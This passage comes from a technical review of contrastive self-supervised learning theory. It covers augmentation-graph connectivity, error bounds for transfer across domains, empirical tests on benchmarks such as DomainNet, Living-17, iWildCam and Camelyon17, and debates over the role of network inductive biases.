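Suppose there are two classes, λ_{k+1} = 1/3, and no view has more than 0.1% of its edge weight going outside its cluster. If every bulldog view has 0.03% of its edge weight going to Brittanys, meaning that three in 10,000 of its positive pairs include a Brittany, then t can be as large as 37 and the bound is 3.5%. At 0.02%, t can't exceed 25 and the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The key condition holds even at 0.0008%, so a link can meet it and still be far too weak to make the bound useful.

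The bound is also informative only when the clusters are very well separated. If a is 1% instead of 0.1%, and λ_{k+1} is still 1/3, the bound is above 1 for every possible s. Nobody has measured a, g or s for a large collection of photographs, so we can't use the theorem to predict an error rate for one.

Its requirement that every single target view have a link to the right source class is also strict. An unusual bulldog may resemble other bulldogs but no Brittany. A second theorem covers such cases by replacing s with an average over each target class. For some large number τ, the average share that goes from a target class to its own source class must be at least τa², and at least τ times the average share that goes to any other source class. With k at least twice the number of clusters and t of order log(1/a)/g², the error is at most of order

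(r/(τg⁸)) log²(1/a).

The walk now takes time to spread through the bulldogs before it crosses to the Brittanys, and g determines how long. If some bulldogs were disconnected from everything else, no classifier trained on the source could reliably label them. Using averages makes the requirement much stricter. At g = 0.1, the factor 1/g⁸ is 100 million, so the links to the right class would have to be more than 100 million times as strong as the links to the wrong one, and the theorem is therefore informative only for tightly connected clusters.

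### Results on photographs

HaoChen and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on Living-17 and Entity-30, two benchmarks built from ImageNet with 17 and 30 classes. In both, the source and the target contain different subgroups of each class, much like Brittanys and bulldogs. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on unlabelled images from both domains with the spectral contrastive loss, and compared target accuracy in percent:

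| Classifier | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 54.7 | 46.4 |
| Feature averaging, t = 1 | 67.4 | 62.3 |
| Feature averaging, t = 2 | 72.0 | 65.1 |

At t = 1, feature averaging was less accurate than the probe on the source but much more accurate on the target. Replacing the fitted probe with class averages produced most of the gain, adding 12.7 and 15.9 points. The second step of the walk added another 4.6 and 2.8. That agrees with the theory, but two values of t are too few to show the predicted rise and fall.

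The linear probe was also a weak baseline. It had no penalty on large weights, which the earlier four-node argument needs to stop the probe from using the mixed direction too heavily. Shen and colleagues got 62.03% on Entity-30 by fitting a probe to SwAV features, compared with 46.4% here and about three points below the best result from feature averaging. On Living-17, they beat feature averaging with 75.12% by training the whole SwAV network further on source labels. These comparisons mix pretraining methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the classifier.

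Label propagation did even better on Entity-30, despite its stronger assumptions. Cai and colleagues started from SwAV features and trained with FixMatch, which makes a network give the same prediction for lightly and heavily altered copies of an image. Target accuracy was 72.60%, compared with 56.73% for training on the source alone and 61.03% for domain-adversarial training. They apply their theory to distances between features as well as between raw images, so pretraining may have brought members of the same class close enough together for labels to spread between them, even if the original images were too far apart.

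Later experiments suggest that contrastive pretraining and self-training help in different ways. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) compared SwAV pretraining alone with SwAV followed by FixMatch. Adding FixMatch raised target accuracy from 74.14% to 82.22% on Living-17 and from 66.01% to 72.00% on Entity-30. Across eight benchmarks, it raised the average from 62.39% to 67.59%. When the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same domain, the average rose by less than one point.

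Garg and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which one feature predicts the class in both domains and another predicts it only in the source. Contrastive pretraining strengthens the first feature relative to the second but doesn't remove the second, so a probe trained on source labels uses both. Its predictions on the target are still good enough to serve as provisional labels, and training the classifier on those labels stops it from relying on the second feature. On this account, a weak connection is enough to get most target labels right, but a probe trained only on the source does worse than the best possible classifier on the same representation.

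If the wrong link is the stronger one, the method fails for any number of steps. In the four-group graph, the difference between the two chances is then negative for every t, as in the earlier swapped case where every photo got the wrong label. *Connect Later* (2024) describes a similar two-class example and relates it to real data. It reports that contrastive pretraining helps much less on iWildCam (wildlife-camera photographs) than on Camelyon17 (tissue slides from different hospitals). Its connectivity estimates for the two datasets are consistent with that difference.

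## Does measured connectivity predict transfer on real data?

Nobody can add up the edge weights between all clock sketches and all clock photos, so Shen and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to tell two groups of augmented images apart and counting its errors. These estimates track target accuracy closely on one benchmark, but measurements on other datasets fit the theory less well.

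### Classification error as a stand-in for edge weight

Shen and colleagues train a ResNet-50 to tell apart strongly augmented images from two groups, such as clock sketches and clock photos, then test it on augmented images it hasn't seen. An error near 50% means the two groups look alike after augmentation, and an error near zero means they hardly overlap. Averaging the error over many pairs of groups gives e_cls for groups that differ only in class, e_dom for groups that differ only in domain, and e_both for groups that differ in both. These averages serve as proxies for p_cls, p_dom and p_both.

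In an ideal case, the error is close to a real connectivity. Suppose there are only two groups, equally common, which produce view v with probabilities P(v) and Q(v). The best possible classifier has an error of

½ Σ min(P(v), Q(v)).

A random walk between originals, by way of a view that both can produce, changes groups with probability

Σ P(v)Q(v)/(P(v) + Q(v)),

which is always between one and two times the classifier's error.

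Two real photographs almost never produce exactly the same augmented view, so the best possible error on them would be close to zero. The measured error instead reflects what a particular network fails to separate after limited training. It can rise because a class has few training images, even if the augmentations stay the same. Measuring it also requires class labels in the target domain, so a developer without them can't use it to predict transfer.

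The table gives average errors in percent. For the feature rows, Shen and colleagues froze a trained network and fitted only a linear classifier. DomainNet contains photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. "Adversarial" refers to domain-adversarial training.

| Dataset and input to the classifier | e_cls | e_dom | e_both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, images | 32.88 | 27.36 | 25.12 |
| DomainNet, SwAV features | 7.03 | 7.54 | 2.46 |
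| DomainNet, adversarial features | 5.65 | 13.64 | 3.89 |
| Living-17, images | 21.43 | 36.58 | 19.55 |
| Living-17, SwAV features | 2.06 | 12.67 | 1.26 |
| Living-17, adversarial features | 3.44 | 18.00 | 3.38 |

In every row, e_both is the smallest error, as the block model requires, but on DomainNet images e_dom exceeds it by only about two percentage points on average, and by less than one point for photographs and sketches. The order can also fail within a single domain. The error for telling apart two classes of photographs is 24.49%, which is below the 28.07% for photographs and paintings of different classes. The condition holds for that pair of domains only after averaging in the error for paintings, whose classes are harder to tell apart (33.71%).

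### Accuracy against older methods

Shen and colleagues compared contrastive pretraining with ordinary supervised training, domain-adversarial training and SENTRY, which trains a network partly on its own predictions for target images. They used 40 DomainNet classes and averaged accuracy over all 12 source-target pairs from the four domains. They also trained on STL-10 and tested on CIFAR-10, two collections of small images with nine classes in common. The table shows target accuracy in percent, using the better of two augmentation settings for each older method.

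| Method | DomainNet | Living-17 | Entity-30 | STL-10 to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 37.68 | 63.29 | 52.68 | 57.40 |
| SENTRY | 26.50 | 69.12 | 54.71 | 53.84 |
| Domain-adversarial | 45.00 | 68.06 | 56.00 | 55.18 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 44.91 | 75.12 | 62.03 | 75.41 |

On STL-10 to CIFAR-10, pretraining only matched the best earlier result, the 75.3% reached by another adaptation method, DIRT-T. The comparison otherwise favored the older methods, because Shen and colleagues chose those methods' settings using target test accuracy but tuned SwAV only once, on Living-17, without labels. The DomainNet averages also combine very different results. From paintings to photographs, SwAV scored 67.08% and adversarial training 50.47%, but from sketches to clip art, SwAV scored 40.59% and adversarial training 55.14%.

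These results show that contrastive pretraining transfers well, but they don't test the theorem directly. The theorem is about a linear probe on a frozen representation, whereas most of these experiments, though not the one on Entity-30, fine-tuned the whole network on source labels.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of unlabelled pretraining images. On Living-17, pretraining only on source images gave 62.71% accuracy, no better than supervised training. Pretraining only on target images gave 70.41%, and using both gave 75.12%. The theory predicts a benefit from including both domains, but cross-domain edges can't explain the 70.41%, because that network saw no source images during pretraining.

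*Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* gives a two-dimensional example of what can go wrong when the target is missing. An encoder achieves the lowest possible contrastive loss on one domain but puts the classes of a second domain on the wrong sides, so a classifier mislabels every input in the second domain. With stronger augmentation, which links members of the same class across the two domains, a classifier using an optimal encoder labels them all correctly.

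### Twelve pairs of domains

To test whether connectivity predicts accuracy, Shen and colleagues fitted a formula to SwAV's results on the 12 DomainNet pairs. Some targets are harder than others, so they measured each source's gain over the worst source for the same target. The fitted formula is

gain ≈ (e_dom/e_both)^14.9 × (e_cls/e_both)^2.7.

A fit based on measured connectivity accounts for 78% of the variation in gains (R² = 0.78). The same kind of fit has an R² of 0.79 and 0.60 for two versions of MoCo, another contrastive method. For the non-contrastive methods, R² is 0.18 for adversarial training and 0.14 for SENTRY in the paper's main text, but 0.37 and 0.15 in its appendix.

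The R² of 0.78 is well above the average of about 0.18 that two irrelevant predictors would give in an ordinary regression on 12 independent points, but these 12 points aren't independent. Swapping source and target leaves e_dom and e_both unchanged, so there are only six values of the ratio that matters most. Four of the points are also the worst sources, whose gain is zero by definition. Shen and colleagues chose both exponents using the same 12 pairs and had no other pairs to check them on.

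The large exponent makes the formula sensitive to small errors in its inputs. For photographs and sketches, e_both is 20.51%, and the predicted gain would more than double if it were one percentage point lower. Averaging over many classes reduces random error in the estimates, but a small classifier bias on one domain could still change the predictions considerably.

The low R² for SENTRY is also weak evidence that connectivity matters only to contrastive methods. With paintings or clip art as the source, SENTRY's accuracy was often between 1% and 4%, about chance for 40 classes. Training may have failed on some pairs, in which case no property of the data would predict the gains well. The best-fitting exponents for both non-contrastive methods were close to SwAV's.

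Connectivity also does little to predict overall accuracy. The older MoCo version averaged 32.93% across the 12 pairs, 12 points below SwAV, although both fits used the same connectivity estimates. At best, the formula shows which pairs of domains transfer better than others for a given training method.

### Removing the images between domains

A more direct test is to change the connectivity and see whether accuracy changes. For each class in Living-17, such as apes, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to separate source images (of some species) from target images (of others). They then pretrained only on the images that the classifier was most confident about. This removed the images that were hard to identify as source or target, which therefore contributed most to e_dom. At every dataset size they tried, target accuracy was lower than after removing the same number of images at random.

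This test comes closer than their others to causal evidence, because it holds the number of images fixed and removes the links that should matter according to the theory. But images that are easy for a classifier may be less varied than a random sample, and pretraining on less varied images could hurt accuracy even if links between domains were irrelevant. Removing equally unusual images that don't lie between the domains would help separate these explanations.

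Shen and colleagues found that the class and domain directions were nearly at right angles and stayed that way after further training on source labels. On DomainNet, this training also raised the average similarity between class directions fitted on the source and on the target from 0.19 to 0.26. Before that training, the similarity was highest for photographs and paintings (0.23) and lowest for paintings and clip art (0.14), which are also the pairs with the highest and lowest e_dom/e_both. The rank correlation between the similarity and this ratio is about 0.77 across all six pairs, which fits the theory, though six pairs are very few.

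### Wildlife cameras and tumour slides

*Connect Later* applied the same measurements to iWildCam and Camelyon17. The iWildCam task is to identify 182 animal species in images from 48 cameras, using labels from 243 other cameras. The Camelyon17 task is to detect tumours in tissue slides from two hospitals, using labels from three others. Accuracy on Camelyon17's target hospitals rose from 65.2% with supervised training to 91.4% with SwAV pretraining. On iWildCam, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives every species equal weight) rose only from 30.4 to 31.2.

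| Dataset | e_cls | e_dom | e_both |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.198 | 0.160 | 0.152 |

The researchers conclude that Camelyon17 meets the condition but iWildCam violates it, because e_cls is below e_both on iWildCam. The gap is only half a percentage point, averaged over 15 randomly chosen pairs of groups from a dataset with 182 classes and hundreds of cameras.

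The half of the condition that fails is also the less important one. As the four-node graph showed, a probe can still classify every photo correctly when p_cls is below p_both, as long as p_dom is above p_both. On iWildCam, e_dom is 1.5 times e_both, a higher ratio than for any pair of DomainNet domains. On Camelyon17, the ratio is only 1.05. Shen and colleagues' formula would therefore predict a gain about 100 times as large on iWildCam as on Camelyon17, the reverse of what happened. The formula wasn't meant to compare datasets, but the two papers' explanations can't both be right in their simplest form.

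The difference may instead come from the pretraining data. The Camelyon17 network learned from unlabelled tissue slides, while the iWildCam network learned from ImageNet, without any of the wildlife cameras' images. The graph the researchers measured for iWildCam is therefore not the graph its network learned from. Better pretraining helped on iWildCam, where a large CLIP model pretrained on images and captions from the internet reached 42.8 after ordinary fine-tuning.

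### Adding the missing links

*Connect Later* proposes keeping the pretrained network and adding the missing links while training on labels. It adds them with targeted augmentations, which change source inputs in ways that the target data is known to differ. For iWildCam, the augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a background from another camera that has recorded the same species. For Camelyon17, it varies the colours of the tissue stains, which differ between hospitals. For a dataset of astronomical objects such as stars and supernovae, it simulates how a nearby object would look from farther away, because most of the labelled objects are nearby.

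The paper illustrates this with a variant of the ring of four pairs described earlier, in which the sketches have strong links to photos of the wrong class. A probe on the pretrained representation then gets all six photos wrong. If a targeted augmentation turns each sketch into the photo of its class in one neighbouring pair, supervised training alone learns that pair but may mislabel the other four photos. Adding pretraining spreads the correct labels from that pair to the other four through the links among the photos.

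The results on real data, measured on the target, fit this account to varying degrees:

| Training | iWildCam (F1) | Camelyon17 (%) | Astronomical objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 30.4 | 65.2 | 61.3 |
| Supervised, targeted augmentation | 36.1 | 90.5 | 67.5 |
| Pretrained | 31.2 | 91.4 | 67.8 |
| Pretrained, targeted augmentation | 36.9 | 94.9 | 79.9 |

The astronomical data fit the prediction best. Pretraining and targeted augmentation each add about six points alone, but almost 19 together. On iWildCam, targeted augmentation accounts for nearly all the gain, and the difference from adding pretraining is within the margin of error. The astronomical data also show that meeting the condition doesn't guarantee good transfer. Their e_dom and e_cls (0.287 and 0.159) are well above their e_both (0.097), yet pretraining alone scored 12 points below pretraining with targeted augmentation.

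Targeted augmentations take expert knowledge to design. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that works on many kinds of data. A Fourier transform splits an image into amplitudes, which mostly carry colour and texture, and phases, which mostly carry shapes. The method mixes in some amplitudes from an image in another domain while keeping the original phases. It then blends in some of the other image's pixels to restore detail.

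Compared with a pretrained network fine-tuned without augmentation, target F1 rose from 31.2 to 36.3 on iWildCam and from 30.1 to 38.3 on recordings of bird calls. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 96.3% on Camelyon17 and from 49.5% to 62.3% on galaxy images from a different telescope. Most of the improvement came from mixing amplitudes. Blending pixels alone reduced accuracy on Camelyon17 to 69.8%.

Wang and colleagues then measured connectivity again under each augmentation. RandAugment, in the second row, applies random combinations of standard distortions. The targeted augmentation, in the third row, pastes animals for iWildCam and varies stain colours for Camelyon17.

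| Augmentation | iWildCam: e_cls, e_dom, e_both | Camelyon17: e_cls, e_dom, e_both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008, 0.007, 0.021 | 0.189, 0.015, 0.002 |
| RandAugment | 0.125, 0.224, 0.130 | 0.186, 0.181, 0.114 |
| Dataset-specific | 0.031, 0.254, 0.063 | 0.116, 0.029, 0.004 |
| Frequency and pixel mixing | 0.030, 0.212, 0.051 | 0.073, 0.120, 0.003 |

On iWildCam, the targeted augmentations raise e_dom/e_both from 1.7 to about 4 but leave e_cls even further below e_both than RandAugment does, so the part of the condition that *Connect Later* found violated still fails. Target F1 nevertheless rises from 33.3 with RandAugment to more than 36, which supports Shen and colleagues' finding that e_dom/e_both matters most.

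Camelyon17 doesn't follow the same pattern. For supervised training, target accuracy is 65.2% without augmentation, 75.5% with RandAugment and 90.5% with varied stain colours. The corresponding values of e_dom/e_both are 7.5, 1.6 and 7.3. The difference e_dom − e_both, which is closer to the theory, doesn't match the order of the accuracies either. Part of the problem is that e_both is only 0.002 without augmentation, so one more error per thousand images would reduce the ratio from 7.5 to 5.

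All these augmentations came after pretraining, so they changed how labels reached the target but not the graph the network had learned from. Mixing images from different domains also makes the domains harder to tell apart almost by definition, so the increase in e_dom is unsurprising and the accuracy results are stronger evidence.

### Pairing different images of the same class

Another way to add links is to change the positive pairs. Alkhalefi, Leontidis and Zhong (2025), in *The Impact of Semantic Pairs on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, built two pretraining sets from the same 187 ImageNet classes, each with 157 pairs per class. In the baseline set, each pair is two augmented views of one photograph, while in the other set the two views come from different photographs of the same kind of object, such as two tow trucks in different places. Choosing these pairs by hand took six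 months.

A classifier trained on STL-10 using a frozen SimCLR network reached 81.76% accuracy when the network was pretrained on ordinary pairs and 85.59% when it was pretrained on semantic pairs. The gap was about as large after four times as much pretraining, so it was not due to the baseline being undertrained. With random cropping as the only augmentation, accuracy fell to 24.25% for ordinary pairs and 64.23% for semantic pairs. A network can match two crops of one photograph by their lighting and colours alone, but to match photographs of two different tow trucks it has to rely mainly on the features of a tow truck.

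The sets have equal numbers of pairs, but the semantic set may contain up to twice as many different photographs. A comparison at smaller sizes suggests that the extra photographs don't explain the whole gain. Accuracy was 81.68% with 50 semantic pairs per class (at most 100 photographs) and 78.97% with 100 ordinary pairs (100 photographs).

The study supports the idea that links within a class improve a representation. It doesn't test whether connectivity predicts transfer from a labelled domain to an unlabelled one, because Alkhalefi and colleagues didn't measure connectivity and had labels for the dataset they tested on. They also used class labels to form the pairs and chose many classes to match those in the test datasets, so the gain is probably larger than an automatic method would achieve.

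### Newer models and scores without target labels

No one appears to have published estimates of e_cls, e_dom and e_both for a current large vision or language model. The evidence comes mainly from ResNets and similar image networks, and none of it concerns text.

Researchers have recently looked instead for scores that don't need labels from the test data. Zhang and colleagues propose one based on how much augmented views overlap, and report that it agrees well with accuracy on downstream tasks. They designed it to choose among contrastive models, not to predict transfer between domains.

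The closest measurement from 2026 is the score that Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, use to choose a pretrained network and a source domain. They average the features of each source class to get its centre. For each target image, they find the distance d₁ to the nearest centre and d₂ to the second nearest, then average

(d₂ − d₁)/d₂

over all target images. The score is near 1 when target images lie much closer to one source class than to any other. Diniz and colleagues report a strong correlation with target accuracy after adaptation on four image benchmarks, including DomainNet. Unlike e_dom, the score can differ between the two directions of transfer, which is useful because adapting from photographs to sketches may be harder than the reverse.

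The score measures how clearly target images fall into source classes but not whether they fall into the right ones. In the four-node example with k = 3, it is about 0.45 both when the probe labels every photo correctly and in the swapped case, when every label is wrong.

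## Is it the augmentations or the network that links distant inputs?

If no two inputs share an augmented view, the augmentation graph splits into one piece per input, and the bounds from earlier sections guarantee nothing. Contrastive learning can still work in this case. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) argues that the augmentations and the loss alone cannot explain this, so a theory must also account for the type of network.

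### Shuffling the inputs

Suppose there are N originals and each view can come from only one of them. The graph then has N separate pieces, so the N smallest eigenvalues of L are all zero. The 2021 error bound divides by λ_{k+1}, which is zero for any k below N.

A better proof wouldn't help, because two representations with the same contrastive loss can differ greatly in how well they classify. Take a representation that classifies well and randomly swap vectors between originals, so that the views of a cat photograph might get the vectors that belonged to the views of a truck. Two views of the same original are as close as before, and views of different originals are as spread out as before, so the contrastive loss hasn't changed. But the classes are now scattered at random, and a probe with k weights, one per coordinate, can't fit random labels on N originals if N is much larger than k.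 For two equally common classes, Saunshi and colleagues prove that any representation has a counterpart whose loss is no higher and whose error is at least 1/2 minus a term of order √(k log N/N). With 100 coordinates and a million originals, that term is about 0.04, up to a constant factor. The result holds for both SimCLR's loss and the spectral contrastive loss.

A little overlap between views of different images still leaves the bound too large to be useful. If the best possible classifier can identify which image a view came from with error τ, then λ_{k+1} is at most 2τ/(1 − k/N). To see how small τ might be, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 to tell which of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in a class a view came from. It was right on more than 99.5% of new views of those images. If τ is 0.005 and k is much smaller than N, λ_{k+1} is at most about 0.01, and the earlier bound on misclassified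 views (4ε/λ_{k+1} + 8ε) is more than 400ε.

But this test uses a dataset, and HaoChen and colleagues already expected a dataset's graph to have almost no edges. In the whole population, each of the 5,000 images would have many near-duplicates, so identifying the right original would be harder. The experiment can't show how much harder, so it doesn't settle whether the population graph is well connected.

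### A case where the network decides

Saunshi and colleagues also give an artificial example in which the whole population is known. Each original is a list of D numbers, all +1 or −1, and its label depends only on the first q. Augmentation leaves those q numbers alone and multiplies the others by a random factor between 0 and 1. This changes only numbers that are irrelevant to the label, but it preserves their signs, so each original can be recovered from any of its views and the graph has 2^D disconnected pieces.

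| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best case, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 100 |
| Worst case, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 50 |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Same network, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear network | 5.134 | 99.5 |

Among the trained networks, the one with the highest loss is the most accurate. The penalty on large weights adds 15 points of accuracy while barely changing the loss, so the training procedure matters as well as the architecture.

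The smallest version of this example has two groups, sketches and photos. Each image consists of two numbers: u is +1 for clocks and −1 for butterflies, and v is +1 for sketches and −1 for photos. Augmentation multiplies v by a random factor between 0 and 1. Sketches never share a view with photos, and clocks never share one with butterflies, so in the earlier four-node notation p_same is 1 and the other three connectivities are 0. The class direction and the mixed direction both have an eigenvalue of 1, so there is no basis in the graph for preferring either one.

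Suppose k = 1 and only the sketches have labels. An unrestricted network can output u for every image, which achieves the lowest possible spectral contrastive loss, −1. It can also output u for sketches and −u for photos, with the same loss. A probe trained on the sketches gets every photo right in the first case and every photo wrong in the second.

A linear network can output only a weighted sum of u and v. Two views of one image always have the same u, but their values of v usually differ. The average product of the two v values is 1/4 and the average square of v is 1/3. Their ratio, 3/4, acts as an eigenvalue of Ā, and for u the ratio is 1. The network therefore learns u, which gives a loss of −1, compared with about −0.56 at best for v. No weighted sum equals u on sketches and −u on photos, so the network cannot represent the bad solution, and the probe classifies every photo correctly.

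With labels only on sketches, the probe classifies photos correctly even though no edges connect the two groups. This works only because the same linear rule happens to hold in both. If clock photos had u = −1 and butterfly photos had u = +1, the linear network would reach the same loss, but the probe would get every photo wrong. The result therefore depends on an assumption about how the network's functions fit the labels instead of an assumption about edges.

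Saunshi and colleagues turn this calculation into a general bound for networks that are linear in a fixed set of features. It has much the same form as the 2021 bound, but its eigenvalues come only from functions the network can compute. In the example with D numbers, these restricted Laplacian eigenvalues are 0 for the first q numbers and 1/4 for the rest, so with k = q, λ_{k+1} is 1/4 instead of 0. If the label is one of the first q numbers, the error is at most 32q times the gap between the network's loss and the lowest loss of any linear network. If the features can express every function of a view, the restricted eigenvalues are the same as the ordinary ones.

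### The same loss, different accuracy

On CIFAR-10, Saunshi and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images. At similar losses, the three had similar accuracy with SimCLR's full set of augmentations, but their accuracy differed without random cropping.

The difference was greatest when the researchers added to each image a few pseudorandom pixels that identified it and survived augmentation, so that no two images could share a view. The transformer and the Mixer reached much lower contrastive losses than the ResNet, but their accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet ignored the extra pixels and classified well, even though its loss was far from the minimum. These losses and accuracies come from images outside the training set, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the gap.

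Similar accuracy under the full set of augmentations doesn't mean that those augmentations are sufficient. By altering the training procedure and slightly changing the ResNet, the researchers found a representation with low loss but poor accuracy under the full set too. Ordinary training evidently avoids such representations, but a low loss alone doesn't rule them out.

They found similar differences in text, using news articles on four topics. One model learned a vector for each word and averaged them, ignoring word order. The other two were a GRU, which reads words in sequence, and a transformer. The word-averaging model reached about 90% accuracy under all four augmentations they tried. When augmentation deleted 30% of the words, the transformer reached a very low loss but failed to separate the topics. When each view was either the first or the second half of an article, both the transformer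 and the GRU failed.

Allowing the whole article as a view as well fixed the problem for both. Overlap doesn't easily explain this, since a whole article is easier to trace to its source than half of one. These were small models trained from scratch with a contrastive loss, so the results don't carry over directly to large language models. But they show that a plausible graph of texts isn't enough to predict what a flexible model will learn from it.

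### Counting only the pieces a network can separate

The 2021 theory already relies on the network, which must be able to express a minimizer of the population loss and have limited complexity. HaoChen and colleagues point out that a proof based on the dataset's own graph would need exponentially many examples, because it couldn't use the network's ability to extrapolate.

This doesn't answer the objection, because the shuffled representation also has a low population loss. In the example with D numbers, even a linear network with k = q can express a minimizer, since the first q numbers minimize the spectral contrastive loss. The bound is still vacuous, because its λ_{k+1} is defined over every possible function of the views.

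HaoChen and Ma (2022) reply more fully in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*. They accept the objection and redefine a cluster. The population must divide into m clusters such that, for each one, the network can output exactly 1 on that cluster and 0 on the others. A cluster may contain many disconnected pieces, as long as the network can't separate them cleanly.

To make this precise, take any function the network can compute, followed by a linear probe. Within a cluster, divide the function's average squared difference over positive pairs by its average squared difference over random pairs. If the function is constant on each of two disconnected pieces but differs between them, the ratio is zero. The theory requires the ratio to be at least some positive number b for every function the network can compute. If a share c of positive pairs crosses between clusters,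 the clusters are equally large and k = m, then some linear probe has a mean squared error of at most

c/(b(1 − mc)).

With ten clusters, c = 0.1% and b = 0.1, this is about 1%. The number of disconnected pieces doesn't appear in the formula.

A linear network can need far fewer coordinates than an unrestricted one. HaoChen and Ma use a slightly different version of the example with D numbers, which multiplies each irrelevant number by its own random factor between 1/2 and 1. If the label is one of the first q numbers, a linear network needs only q coordinates, whereas an unrestricted one can fail with up to 2^(D−1), which is 524,288 when D is 20.

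Other restrictions merge pieces differently. A network whose output changes only gradually has to give similar representations to nearby pieces. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it can merge pieces that differ only in where an informative patch appears. In the paper's example, if the patch has three binary values and could start at any of 100 positions, eight coordinates are enough for the convolutional network, while a fully connected network can fail with fewer than 400.

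To test the idea on CIFAR-10, they trained four networks to produce m coordinates, made the coordinates uncorrelated and equal in scale, and measured the average squared distance between the two views in a positive pair. An average of zero would mean the network had found m perfectly separate groups, while unrelated views would average close to 2.

| Coordinates (m) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Wide ResNet | Vision transformer |
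|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| 30 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.163 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| 300 | 0.521 | 0.459 | 0.340 | 0.389 |

An increase from top to bottom is almost guaranteed, because the directions on which positive pairs agree best come first. HaoChen and Ma take the increase as support for their assumption that networks can separate about ten groups well but not hundreds. The size of the numbers in the last row is more informative. If the graph had a piece for every image, an unrestricted network would score zero at m = 300, and none of these networks came close. Perhaps they can't represent such a solution, or perhaps training didn't find it. The theory leaves out the training procedure, which made a 15-point difference in the table for Saunshi and colleagues' example.

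The theorem also requires k to equal m exactly. If k is larger, a restricted network may fill the coordinates with less useful functions and leave out some that the task needs. Developers don't know m and usually choose k for other reasons, so the theorem explains how a network can succeed on a fragmented graph but doesn't give them a way to choose k.

### Can strong augmentation connect a class by itself?

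Zhang and colleagues defend the role of augmentation. They assume that shared views connect all the originals in each class, at least through chains, and that every representation has length 1. Their bound for a classifier based on class averages is

classification loss ≤ contrastive loss + 2Rδ + 4√ν + e/√M.

Here R is the largest number of steps between two members of a class, called the radius, and δ is the greatest distance between the representations of the two views in any positive pair. ν is the share of positive pairs whose views have different labels, M is the number of negative examples, and e is about 2.718. Both losses are adjusted for the number of terms they compare. The contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which practitioners use widely. A similar lower bound limits how far the losses can differ in the other direction.

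The proof follows the chain between two members of a class. Each step changes the representation by at most δ, so their representations are at most Rδ apart. Another version of the bound replaces R with a quantity based on the second-largest eigenvalue mentioned earlier. If δ is zero, all members of a class have the same representation, regardless of the chain's length.

With a realistic δ, the term 2Rδ matters a great deal. Both losses can range only from −2 to 2, and if R = 10 and δ = 0.1, the term is 2, half of that range.

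The argument also relies more on the assumption about δ than it first appears to. An edge counts even if the shared view is extremely rare, so the classes could be connected even though a ResNet can identify a view's original 99.5% of the time. But δ also has to hold for the rarest positive pairs, which hardly affect the average that training minimizes. Edges too rare to influence training can therefore satisfy the connectivity assumption while making the assumption about δ implausible.

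Zhang and colleagues also calculate that the minimum augmentation strength needed to connect N random points in a class is proportional to (log N/N²)^(1/d), where d is the dimension. At 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a thousand times as many images would lower the required strength by less than 1%. Simple noise strong enough to connect a class would probably also mix it with other classes, which is how they explain practitioners' reliance on crops and colour changes.

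Their experiment on CIFAR-10 varies how much of the image a random crop keeps:

| Share of the image kept | Linear probe accuracy (%) | What the measured graph looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 25 | Most images isolated |
| 8–100% | 75 | 96.4% of edges within a class |
| 1–3% | 29 | 87.6% of edges between classes |

With ten equally common classes, about 90% of randomly drawn edges would connect different classes, so the smallest crops leave almost no information about class in the graph. The middle row is good evidence that moderately strong crops can link images of the same class. However, the researchers couldn't search for exactly matching views, so they took 20 views of each image and drew an edge if two views were similar enough in a pretrained network's representation. The measured graph therefore already reflects which images the network represents as similar.

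The same is true of their score for choosing between models. It counts how often a view lies closer to some view of another image than to the farthest view of its own image, and compares this count before and after training. Across models trained with different augmentations, one version of the score correlated with accuracy at 0.954. The contrastive loss mostly stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 while accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, which supports Saunshi and colleagues' claim that the loss is a poor guide to accuracy.

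### Which graph governs transfer?

In another attempt to leave the network out of the explanation, Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove an error bound that holds for an encoder of any architecture and size, in *Understanding Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning via RKHS Approximation and Regression*. They assume instead that the function to be learned is nearly unchanged by augmentation. The bound depends on how well the encoder captures the leading eigenfunctions and on the augmentation complexity, κ. The ratio A(x|x̄)/w(x) is how many times likelier the original x̄ is to produce the view x than a random original is. Averaging this ratio over the views of x̄ gives one value for each original, and κ² is the largest of these values.

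In the original five-view graph, κ² is 3. It would be 1 if all originals produced the same views. If N equally common originals share no views, κ² is N. The generalization gap grows with κ, so this bound also fails when the graph splits into disconnected parts. The network still matters because it affects how well the encoder captures the eigenfunctions.

*A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) starts with a target representation and works out which augmentations would produce it. It does this for kernel models, which are linear in a fixed set of features. The answer depends heavily on the model, even when the target representation is the same, so a given augmentation can't be good or bad for every network. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025), the best augmentations look quite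 different from the usual cropping and rotation.

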